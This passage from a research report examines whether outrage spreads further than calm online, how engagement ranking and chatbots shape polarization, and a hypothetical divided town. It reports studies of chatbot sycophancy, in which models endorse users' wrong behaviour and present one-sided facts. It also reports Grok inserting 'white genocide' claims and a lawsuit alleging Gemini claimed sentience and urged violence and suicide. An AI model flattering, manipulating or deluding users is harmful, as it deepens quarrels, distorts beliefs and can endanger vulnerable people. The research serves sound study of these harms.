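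If it's right, the same rule should apply to inflaming people. A general burst of anger at the other camp would fade within days, much like general warmth, but a specific accusation, such as that a named school board member took a bribe, could last for months if nobody corrected it. People trying to reduce hostility would then do better to find and answer such accusations than to make people feel friendly, and those trying to inflame it would do better to invent them. Researchers could test this by using the same chatbot to raise or lower both a specific belief and general warmth, then surveying everyone a month later. The inflaming half of the experiment could use a true accusation that participants hadn't heard, to avoid leaving anyone with a false belief.

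## Whether outrage spreads further than calm

A chatbot conversation reaches one person, but a post can reach thousands because readers pass it on and platforms recommend it. If inflammatory posts travel further than calming ones, the inflaming team in the town could win even if its messages persuaded each reader no more than the calming team's did. An accusation that a school board member took a bribe might reach many people who never see the rebuttal.

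Posts spread partly because people choose to share them, and people may prefer to share things that make them angry. Platforms also rank posts by predicted engagement, showing each user more of what an algorithm expects them to share, reply to or linger over. In Northwestern University's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (2024), William Brady, who has led much of the research on outrage, blames both and says that each makes the other worse. The distinction matters because a platform can replace only the algorithm.

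### What people choose to share

The best-known evidence is about false news. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, each starting with a claim that fact-checkers had investigated. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false chains routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them.

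The researchers attributed this to novelty. False claims differed more than true ones from what users had seen over the previous 60 days. Replies to false claims expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true claims expressed more sadness, joy and trust.

These results are only indirectly about conflict, since a false story can be a harmless urban legend and a true one can infuriate people. More worryingly, false political news spread further and faster than any other kind of false news. But the sample contained only claims that fact-checkers had chosen to check, so it doesn't show how ordinary, undisputed news spreads.

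In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted "moral-emotional" words in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. These are words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional ones. On average, each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 20% more retweets.

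This result is easy to mistake for proof that outrage goes viral. The dictionaries also contained positive words, and which kind spread better depended on the topic:

| Topic | Retweets per negative word | Retweets per positive word |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | +19% | +9% (just short of significance) |
| Same-sex marriage | −13% | +92% |
| Climate change | +31% | +3% (not significant) |

Most tweets about same-sex marriage at the time were supportive, and people mainly shared the warm ones. Anger was linked to more sharing on climate change but less on same-sex marriage. Sadness was the only emotion linked to less sharing on every topic. People seem to have shared whatever matched the mood of the discussion, so hopeful posts might do well in a town that had begun to expect a settlement, but probably not in the middle of a fight.

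Attacks on opponents may increase sharing more than emotion does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, an effect much stronger than that of emotional language. Of these findings, this is also the closest to the premise that outrage spreads further than calm, since posts about the other party are often written to make readers dislike it.

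Even this preference can change quickly. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts in the United States in 2024. Hostility toward the other party was usually the best predictor of engagement on both sides. Right after the assassination attempt on Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, expressing solidarity with one's own party became significantly more predictive. Such solidarity doesn't reconcile people with their opponents, but it is less inflammatory than attacking them.

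### Outrage with and without lies

If outrage spreads mainly because it accompanies falsehood, keeping AI models truthful would also limit its spread. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) separated outrage from falsehood in eight studies of Facebook and Twitter data and two experiments. The observational data covered more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, and the researchers classified links by professional raters' judgments of their sources.

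Links from unreliable sources provoked more outrage than links from reliable ones. On Twitter, the odds that responses contained outrage were nearly twice as high on average for unreliable sources, and a difference remained when the researchers compared links posted by the same users. People also shared outrage-provoking links more, whether or not the source was reliable. The sharing result is hard to interpret because popular posts collect both more shares and more angry reactions, but on Facebook it held up when the researchers controlled for audience size.

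One of the experiments gives cleaner evidence. In it, 730 Americans said how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines, some true and some false. They were more willing to share headlines that evoked more outrage, and whether a headline was true made no detectable difference. A rule limiting an AI model to accurate claims would therefore do little to stop the inflaming team from benefiting from outrage, as long as the team could find true stories that make people angry.

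Facebook users were also more likely to share outrage-provoking links without opening them, which suggests that accuracy was not their main concern. But the same was true of links that provoked other emotions. In the second experiment, with 745 people, outrage did not make participants measurably worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

### The letters X, Y and Z

Most of this evidence is correlational, and correlations in social media data can mislead. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced the 2017 result in the original data, then tested for it in six other sets of tweets on topics such as COVID-19, Brexit and the #MeToo movement. Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in only two of the six. The researchers could add the original study's controls only for those two, and with the controls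 the association remained in one.

They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more retweets in four of the six sets. In five of the six, it predicted retweets better than the number of moral-emotional words did. One plausible reason is that longer tweets contain more of everything. The researchers also showed that the estimated effect of moral-emotional words could be positive, negative or insignificant, depending on the set of tweets and on reasonable choices about controls and outliers.

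Brady, Rathje and colleagues responded with much more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025). In their preregistered replication, which used 849,266 messages, each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. They also combined 27 studies by five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated an average of 12% (confidence interval 6% to 19%). The association is evidently real on average, though smaller than the original 20%. But combining correlations doesn't show that the words cause the sharing, so Burton's main objection still applies.

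Results also vary a lot around the average. *Understanding Stay-at-home Attitudes through Framing Analysis of Tweets* (2022) found that positive tweets spread slightly better and that moral language made no significant difference. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals for an issue. When the issue was a structural problem of governance, the effect weakened and could reverse. The team trying to inflame conflict in the town would therefore do better to accuse a particular official than to complain about how the county funds its schools.

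Other research focuses on arousal, meaning how stirred up a message leaves people. *Immigrant-critical alternative media in online conversations* summarizes work by Berger and Milkman in which high-arousal emotions, positive or negative, drove sharing, while sadness could reduce it. A message with a calm tone would therefore spread poorly, but a message that lowers hostility can be funny, moving or surprising. The megastudy's best treatment was a beer advertisement, which its makers presumably wanted people to enjoy and share.

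### How a small lead compounds

Even a modest advantage in sharing could matter, because shares lead to further shares. Suppose each exposure to a post leads on average to R further exposures, as some readers share it and the platform shows it to others. If A people see the post at first, the total number of exposures is

A + AR + AR² + … = A / (1 − R)

provided that R is below 1. To take invented numbers, a post that starts with 1,000 readers ends up with 2,000 exposures if R is 0.5 and 2,500 if R is 0.6. A 20% increase in R has produced a 25% increase in reach.

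The gain depends on how well the post was already spreading. The same 20% increase adds only about 2% to total reach if R is 0.1, but makes total reach five times as large if R is 0.8.

Most posts get few or no shares. In the 2017 study by Brady and colleagues, at least 70% of the tweets on each topic were never retweeted. In *Understanding Stay-at-home Attitudes through Framing Analysis of Tweets*, 86% of tweets got at most one retweet and only 3.3% got more than ten. Making a typical post slightly more shareable therefore adds almost nothing to its reach. The inflaming team would gain mainly from a few widely shared posts, which makes its advantage hard to predict and easy to miss in averages.

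The formula counts exposures rather than people, so in a small town many of the later exposures would go to residents who had already seen the post. The meta-analysis's figure of 12% per word also can't be used as a change in R, because a tweet's retweet count already includes retweets by people who saw it through someone else's retweet.

### What engagement ranking adds

Measuring an algorithm's contribution requires separating it from users' own choices about whom to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants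 then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

The tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) and more anger (0.47 SD, or 0.75 SD among political tweets alone). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). So ranking by engagement favors hostile posts, and people see more hostility than their choice of accounts to follow would produce on its own.

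Users didn't seem to want this. They valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed overall (0.06 SD), but they valued its political tweets less (0.18 SD). The algorithm apparently selected for what people react to, which differs from what they say they want to see.

Milli and colleagues therefore built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking users what they want may make a feed more pleasant without making it less inflammatory. A variant that broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward political opponents did much better, though the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

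The audit compared feeds at a single moment, which could understate the algorithm's influence. If writers learn that angry posts get more attention, they will write more of them, and the chronological feed will become angrier too. Experiments also provide some evidence that hostility attracts attention. ProMarket describes one in which 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) cite it in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* as causal evidence that toxic posts increase engagement.

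### Changing the feed for real users

So far, turning off engagement ranking mostly hasn't calmed people, as we would expect it to if the ranking inflamed them. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In related experiments, they removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

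Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people turn an algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved toward conservative positions on policy and current events by about 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched away from it didn't move back. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm leading users to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they turn it off.

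That might explain why turning an algorithm off changes so little, but it doesn't explain why neither turning it on nor turning it off had a significant effect on affective polarization. Those estimates were fairly precise. Milli and colleagues found that hostile tweets can make people feel worse about their opponents right after reading them, but that feeling may not build up over weeks. An engagement algorithm also promotes many posts unrelated to politics, so switching it on or off is a weaker test than moving only the hostile posts. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts on X, they shifted feelings about opponents by about two points in a ten-day experiment.

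The largest test of alternative algorithms is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues had 9,386 people install a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking. The others got one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning;
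- doing the same while also moving down insults and moral outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about the two parties;
- replacing them with posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value;
- adding news from credible and ideologically varied sources.

Together, the five algorithms lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler toward their own party. The algorithms that added news or moved hostile posts down had the clearest effects, of just over 0.04 SD each. Support for partisan violence didn't measurably change.

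This is a very small effect, and the statistical evidence for it isn't strong. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and polarization only narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance. Still, all five estimates pointed in the same direction. Most depolarization treatments that have been studied have larger effects that fade within weeks, whereas a platform could leave a new algorithm running indefinitely. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

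Changing the ranking had little effect on how much time people spent on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. At least on X, a less hostile feed doesn't seem to be less engaging, contrary to the usual assumption. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, though, especially when the new algorithm added news or challenged stereotypes.

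### A platform of simulated users

Field experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. They can't show what would happen if a whole platform changed, so some researchers have built simulated platforms. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created one with 500 users, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a profile based on a respondent to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user wrote a post about a news story, reposted something or followed someone.

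The simulated users sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follows staying within a political group. A tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1. Larooij and Törnberg argue that these problems come from a feedback loop that needs no complex algorithm. A repost puts the author in front of new people, some of them follow, and the author's next post starts with a larger audience.

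Their basic platform still used engagement ranking, however, filling half of each feed with popular posts by people the user didn't follow. Of the six remedies they tested, the chronological feed removed this ranking most directly. Attention became much more equal, but users remained just as divided by party, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger.

The most effective way to reduce partisan influence was to favor posts that scored high on empathy and reasoning. This substantially weakened the link between partisanship and attention, but the share of follows within political groups fell only from about 92% to 87%, and attention became slightly more concentrated. Showing people more posts by their opponents had almost no effect, and the same was true of hiding users' biographies. Hiding follower and repost counts mainly made users follow and repost more.

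The main objection is that the simulation's users were language models, which may play partisans as caricatures, as the chatbots in the synthetic contact experiments did. The simulation also measured who followed and reposted whom, but not whether users came to hate each other. It shows that segregated networks can arise from very simple rules, but it can't show that those rules explain the hostility on real platforms.

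Comparing such simulations with human experiments could show how far to trust them. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, put 13,835 simulated users on an artificial version of X and added news to some of their feeds. Engagement with news rose, as it had in a field experiment with people, and the increase was similar in proportion to the extra news shown. But engagement with news was seven times as high when the researchers put the same two news posts at the top of the feed as when they placed them at random.

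Li and colleagues had no human benchmark for that second result. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but these models read all 40 posts at once and did not stop partway through, so they may have favored the top for reasons peculiar to language models. Simulations like this may be useful for choosing which remedies to test on people, but they are a poor basis for concluding that none will work.

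### From reach to hostility

Outrage seems to spread further than calm, especially when it targets political opponents on a platform that ranks posts by engagement. The amount of harm depends on who sees the extra posts and how those posts affect them.

Much of the extra audience is on the author's own side. In the 2017 data, moral-emotional language in posts about gun control and climate change increased retweets more within political camps than between them. A post that spreads only among people who already agree with it might change nobody's mind, but it can still make partisans more hostile, as posts from their own side did in Piccardi's experiment.

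A shared post also affects people much less than a conversation does. Someone may pass on a headline to show loyalty, and their followers may glance at it and scroll past. Changing people's entire feeds for months moved their feelings by a point or two, while the best single videos and conversations moved them by around ten points when measured right afterward. So a post could reach far more people and still have only a small effect on each of them.

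Small average effects could still hide serious harm. A post that leaves most of a town unmoved might reach the one resident who is ready to throw a brick, and that effect would barely show up in surveys of average feelings. People may also mistake what they see online for what their neighbors think. A podcast summary from the Niskanen Center describes research by Brady in which people overestimated the moral outrage of others online and conformed to the norms they saw there. If a few accounts write much of the hostile material, a resident could conclude that everyone in the other camp hates them, even though most of that camp hardly posts.

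A company can change its ranking rules in an afternoon, far faster than it could change people's taste for outrage. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that the commercial cost could be small, but even a small cost can deter a company that gains nothing from calmer users. Whether outrage spreads further than calm therefore depends partly on how platforms choose to rank posts. If a platform promoted posts that both camps valued, the team trying to calm conflict might have the advantage.

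### What AI adds to spread

Engagement ranking is a use of AI, but it existed long before chatbots. Language models could add to outrage's advantage if they wrote posts that people were more likely to share. The main studies of sharing can't show whether they do, because most of their data predate ChatGPT and none compared posts written by language models with posts written by people.

The closest evidence is mixed. Vosoughi and colleagues found that bots, which were then far less capable than current models, sped up the spread of true and false news equally, so false news spread further because of human choices. More recently, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* found that replies written with ChatGPT's help were less hostile than other replies. People who use a model for ordinary writing may make discussion calmer, but someone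 who wants hostile posts can ask a model to write them.

AI's clearest contribution is volume. In the stay-at-home data, roughly one post in 30 got more than ten retweets. At that rate, a person who writes three posts a day would get one such post about every ten days, while a team whose model writes 300 a day would get about ten daily. The team's posts might do worse than ordinary ones, since they would compete with one another for attention and many would come from accounts that nobody follows.

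Volume doesn't by itself favor either team. In the reach formula, more posts mean a larger initial audience A, and multiplying A by 100 for both teams leaves the ratio of their reach unchanged. AI would change that ratio only if it raised R more for one team. It might help the inflaming team test hundreds of accusations and keep the one that spreads best. The calming team could use the same method and may gain more from it, because a reassuring message usually needs more work before anyone wants to share it. There is little evidence yet for either possibility.

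Language models have also made it practical to rank posts by what they mean, whereas an engagement algorithm can promote a post without measuring whether it is cruel or thoughtful. All five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used language models to classify posts, as did Piccardi's experiment. Ranking posts this way helps efforts to reduce conflict, but only if platforms or their users adopt it.

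Finally, AI is most persuasive in private conversations, whose R is close to zero unless the person talks about them afterward. In the conspiracy experiments, debunking had about three times as large an effect as promoting on what people were willing to post. If AI persuasion happens mostly in private chats, outrage's advantage on social media will matter less than it did for earlier kinds of propaganda.

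## What ordinary chatbot use does to opinions and quarrels

In most conversations with AI, no one is using it to persuade the user. People ask about a medicine, a news story or a fight with a sister, and any change in their opinions is a side effect. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and a survey in which a quarter of American adults reported using chatbots daily. In the divided town, both teams would be trying to influence residents who already ask a chatbot about the schools and about each other.

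Some observers think chatbots moderate people's views by giving everyone much the same expert-informed answers. Others think chatbots harden those views by flattering each user and taking that user's side.

### Chatbots as a kind of network television

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides communication technologies into those that make a population's views of reality diverge and those that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge by spreading Protestant ideas and letting readers compare texts that contradicted each other. American network television had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime showed one of three newscasts.

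Matthews thinks chatbots resemble the newscasts. After an immigration agent killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X argued about whether she had tried to run him over. Some asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which answered that she had not and that the agent was not justified in using lethal force. This annoyed many of the conservatives in the discussion. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Developers train all these models on much the same text. Until a user supplies some context, each model behaves in basically the same way for everyone, whereas a social media feed differs for every user from the start.

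The philosopher Dan Williams took the argument further in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he argues that social media turned political commentary into a performance for likes and reposts, while developers build chatbots to be accurate and useful. Chatbots are also polite, and they can address one person's particular doubts, which no mass medium could do. The debunking experiments support that last point. But Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of the models.

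### Burn-Murdoch's simulated users

John Burn-Murdoch tried to put numbers on the idea in the Financial Times on March 28, 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that he drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans' political views. In UnHerd (2026), the technologist James Rosen-Birch describes the method. Language models played the users. Burn-Murdoch gave half of them opinions taken from survey data, gave the other half none, and had them discuss political subjects with the leading chatbots. He then calculated where each user would end up:

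new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Hvylya reports that Grok pushed users toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed them about as hard toward the center-left. Most users would therefore drift slightly to one side, but people at either extreme would move toward the center whichever chatbot they used.

Much of this convergence comes from the formula. Suppose two residents stand at 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale and the chatbot gives both of them an answer at 50. They end up at 26 and 74, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. If the chatbot leans to one side and answers both at 60, they end up at 28 and 76, and the gap is again 48. Even if the chatbot answered halfway between 50 and each user's position, at 35 and 65, the gap would shrink to 54. The formula can increase polarization only if the chatbot's answers are further apart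 than the users' own positions.

So the informative part of the simulation is how little the chatbots adapted their answers to the user. Rosen-Birch accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring flattery, but Hvylya says the pattern held after he allowed for it. Rosen-Birch's objection to the 20% weight is harder to answer. Burn-Murdoch justified that weight by citing *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which the models had instructions to persuade people. Someone who asks a factual question and skims the answer probably changes their opinion much less. With a weight of 2%, the 60-point gap would shrink only to 58.8 points.

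*AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (Mihm, 2026) cites two pieces of evidence from outside the simulation. In a study in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, people who discussed political issues with chatbots tended to moderate their views. In a Brennan Center for Justice report, chatbots gently pushed back on claims of election fraud. But more moderate views don't necessarily bring warmer feelings, as Walter's experiment on Ukraine showed.

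*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that both sides exaggerate. It predicts that AI will mostly reinforce what people already read and do, since most people will go on consuming little political news. Chatbots can't moderate the politics of people who use them only for other things, such as recipes.

### What could undo the moderation

People can also come to agree on the wrong view. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in Alabama. A few years later Smith could have said the same things without trouble. A medium that keeps to respectable opinion may reduce open conflict by leaving an injustice unchallenged. Williams and Mihm both accept that this is a drawback, because experts are sometimes wrong and somebody has to be free to say so.

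The owner of a central system can also bias its answers. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate the danger. That attempt was too clumsy to go unnoticed, but a subtler change in which sources a chatbot relies on would be harder to spot. If the owner wanted to inflame conflict, the uniformity that Matthews welcomes would mean that the message reached every user at once.

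Competition may be a bigger threat to convergence than any single owner. Network news was uniform partly because there were only three networks, and as Matthews points out, a channel gains much more by being different when it has dozens of rivals than when it has two. Mihm counts 82 national cable networks in the early 1990s and 174 by 1998, and links that growth to the polarization that followed. Chatbots could also diverge, with companies selling each camp the model it prefers.

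Kotran gives a reason to doubt this. AI companies build their models first for businesses, and lawyers and bankers need accurate answers. Cable channels never had customers like that. This is probably the best argument that the models' answers will keep agreeing on public facts. It is less reassuring about private matters, because a model that is accurate about contracts can still give a user the answer he wants about his neighbor.

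### Flattery and private quarrels

Researchers call that second habit sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. Developers tune models partly on users' immediate satisfaction, and people like agreement. Brady and Finkel (2026) think AI causes the harms of social media in a more potent form, and sycophancy is the main evidence for views like theirs.

The most relevant experiments concern personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 models' answers with people's and found that the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. Those tested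 included GPT-4o, which newer systems have since replaced, so current rates may differ.

Three experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or criticized it. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a flattering or a critical model. The flattering model endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how people who got flattery differed from those who got criticism.

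| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, where people had their own memories to draw on, but willingness to make peace still fell by half a point, or 10%. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. One reason may be that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

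People rated the flattering model's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. A company that tunes its model on such ratings will tend to make it more flattering, even if no one intends to inflame quarrels.

The experiments show that a critical model leaves people readier to make up than the flattering kind that companies were selling. They don't show that ordinary chatbots make quarrels worse, because they had no neutral group, and some or even all of the gap could come from critical replies making people more conciliatory. The researchers say they tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. The human standard used for comparison is also demanding, since it comes largely from strangers on a forum and professional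 advice columnists. Someone who would otherwise have complained to a loyal friend might have heard "you did nothing wrong" anyway.

A chatbot that tells users they are right could make the calming team's work harder. If two neighbors have shouted at each other over the school closure and each asks a chatbot who was right, both may hear that they were. Neither apologizes, and the quarrel goes on. Fetchenhauer and colleagues suspected that people who feel slighted treat the next person worse, so the lack of an apology could also harm the neighbors' relationships with other people in town.

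### Flattery about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a chatbot that validated people's views made those views more extreme and people more certain of them. Conversations with a chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect. The validating chatbot also inflated people's belief that they were more intelligent and empathetic than average.

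Given a choice, people consistently picked the flattering chatbot. They also saw it as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. This is a problem for the moderating hypothesis, because a model has to disagree with people to make their views less extreme, and they may then decide it is partisan and switch to another. The conservatives who disliked Grok's answer about the shooting in Minneapolis were in that position.

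The results seem to conflict with Walter's experiment, in which few people's views became more extreme after talking to a validating chatbot. Rathje, Ye and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They traced the increase in extremity and certainty to a one-sided presentation of facts, and found that validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Validation may therefore have little effect on opinions unless the chatbot also presents facts selectively. That would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades largely through the number of claims it makes.

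One-sided facts could mislead even a careful person. Suppose a resident thinks it 60% likely that the school board cheated her side, or odds of 3 to 2. Her chatbot finds five true facts, each twice as likely to exist if the board cheated as if it didn't. Each fact doubles the odds, so together they raise them to 48 to 1, or about 98%. If the chatbot had also found five equally strong facts pointing the other way, she would be back at 60%. Her mistake is to treat facts selected to please her as a fair sample. The United Nations University describes a formal model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which a sycophantic chatbot can drive even a perfectly rational user to delusion.

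How often this happens in normal use depends on how one-sided ordinary chatbots are, since experimenters can make a model more flattering than a company would. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) compared an unmodified model with one instructed to be sycophantic, using a puzzle in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. The two models inflated people's confidence by about the same amount. The puzzle wasn't political, but the result suggests that the flattering chatbots in these studies don't greatly exaggerate the effects of ordinary ones.

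The two hypotheses may each be right about different questions. A chatbot can use the public record to answer what a video shows or whether an election was stolen, without knowing who is asking. But if someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother, the chatbot has only their account. Matthews names sycophancy as his main doubt, and suspects that it mostly affects a minority of users who have given a model a lot of context. People who ask about a personal quarrel soon give it that much context, because they can't describe the quarrel without taking a side. In the town, chatbots could bring the camps closer on what is in the budget while making it harder for two neighbors to forgive each other.

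### Cases of radicalization

Chatbots may affect a few people far more than these averages suggest. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* (2026) argues that chatbots can start a person's radicalization as well as assist it. Its main example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in the autumn of 2025. His family is suing Google.

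The lawsuit alleges that Gavalas began using Google's Gemini in August to plan travel and get help with writing. After he switched to its voice mode, it told him that it was sentient and in love with him, and convinced him that federal agents were watching him to suppress evidence of AI consciousness. On September 29 it sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy both a truck that supposedly carried a humanoid robot and any witnesses. He went, but no truck came. The family says the chatbot later encouraged him to kill himself.

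His death, the lawsuit and Google's reply are matters of record. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play, and that it works to keep its models from losing touch with reality but "unfortunately they're not perfect." So the company disputes the nature of the conversations more than whether they took place. The claim that Gemini caused Gavalas to plan an attack is an inference, and so is The New Republic's larger claim that chatbots initiate radicalization. Judging either claim would require the complete conversations, to see who introduced each idea, and some knowledge of Gavalas's state of mind before August. The article says he seemed well adjusted, but families and colleagues often say that afterward.

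It is also unclear how much the case has to do with conflict between groups. The alleged conspiracy involved federal agents, but the family's account describes something more like a private delusion than a political cause. The case resembles radicalization in that a person came close to violence against strangers for reasons that a chatbot had apparently endorsed.

Cases like this can't show how common the danger is. With 1.2 billion weekly users, an effect on one person in ten million would produce 120 cases, enough for heavy news coverage but too few to show up in any survey. News reports are also lopsided, because when a chatbot talks an angry man out of hurting someone, there is no lawsuit and probably no article. Still, if a small number of aggressive people matter most in political violence, as Kleinfeld argues, rare effects are worth taking seriously even if the average user becomes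 calmer.

### Why people argue back less

People may resist a chatbot less than they would resist a person, whichever view it argues for. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them were talking to a language model instructed to argue for the opposite of what they believed, but some thought they were talking to another participant. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

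Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described it as having no real opinions or only fixed ones. When a friend disagrees with us, we look for counterarguments partly to change the friend's mind, and without that motive we may simply listen.

If Tomaino is right, the AI's lead over human persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues might have been larger had participants known which they were talking to. But exercise schedules are a mild subject, and people may argue as readily with an AI as with a human about abortion or the closure of their children's school. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery and criticism affected people equally whether they attributed the reply to a human or an AI. Participants in that experiment read a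 single reply and had no chance to argue, so the result doesn't contradict Tomaino.

Reduced resistance probably helps a moderating chatbot most, since it has to contradict people to move them. A flattering chatbot gives its user little to argue with. Reduced resistance could still help it if it went further than the user had, for example by agreeing that a neighbor was rude and then suggesting that everyone on the neighbor's side is like that. The user might object if a friend made that leap but not if the chatbot did.

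### What a decisive study would measure

To learn how ordinary chatbot use affects opinions and quarrels, researchers would have to compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who don't, over several months. They would need to measure political positions and hostility toward political opponents, and to ask participants about actual quarrels, including whether they apologized. Surveying the other person in the quarrel would help, because the chatbot's flattery affects what people say about their own behavior.

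The effect would also depend on what the chatbot replaced. Kotran's argument is about people who use a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed. Someone who uses it in place of an angry group chat may become calmer, but someone who uses it in place of a frank friend may not. A trial that didn't separate these cases could find no effect on average.

No long trial has tested whether ordinary chatbot use makes people quarrel more or less. Velez and colleagues come closest with an eight-week field experiment on everyday chatbot use, but all their participants had a chatbot, and the experiment measured opinions on a universal basic income.

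Keeping people away from chatbots for months would be difficult now that so many use them at work. A more practical experiment would give everyone the same chatbot and randomly vary how readily it agrees with them, with a neutral setting between flattery and criticism. Each group would need about 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 SD difference in hostility between two groups. An AI company could recruit that many volunteers in a day, and the researchers would need fewer if they adjusted for participants' earlier answers.

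## Reaching people outside experiments, and who wants to inflame them

In nearly every experiment so far, researchers chose a subject, paid participants to read or chat about it, and measured the result. The two teams in the divided town have no guarantee of attention, since a resident with a job and two children may never open a message from either. The premise about access is that the inflaming team will find it easier to get its messages opened.

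### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

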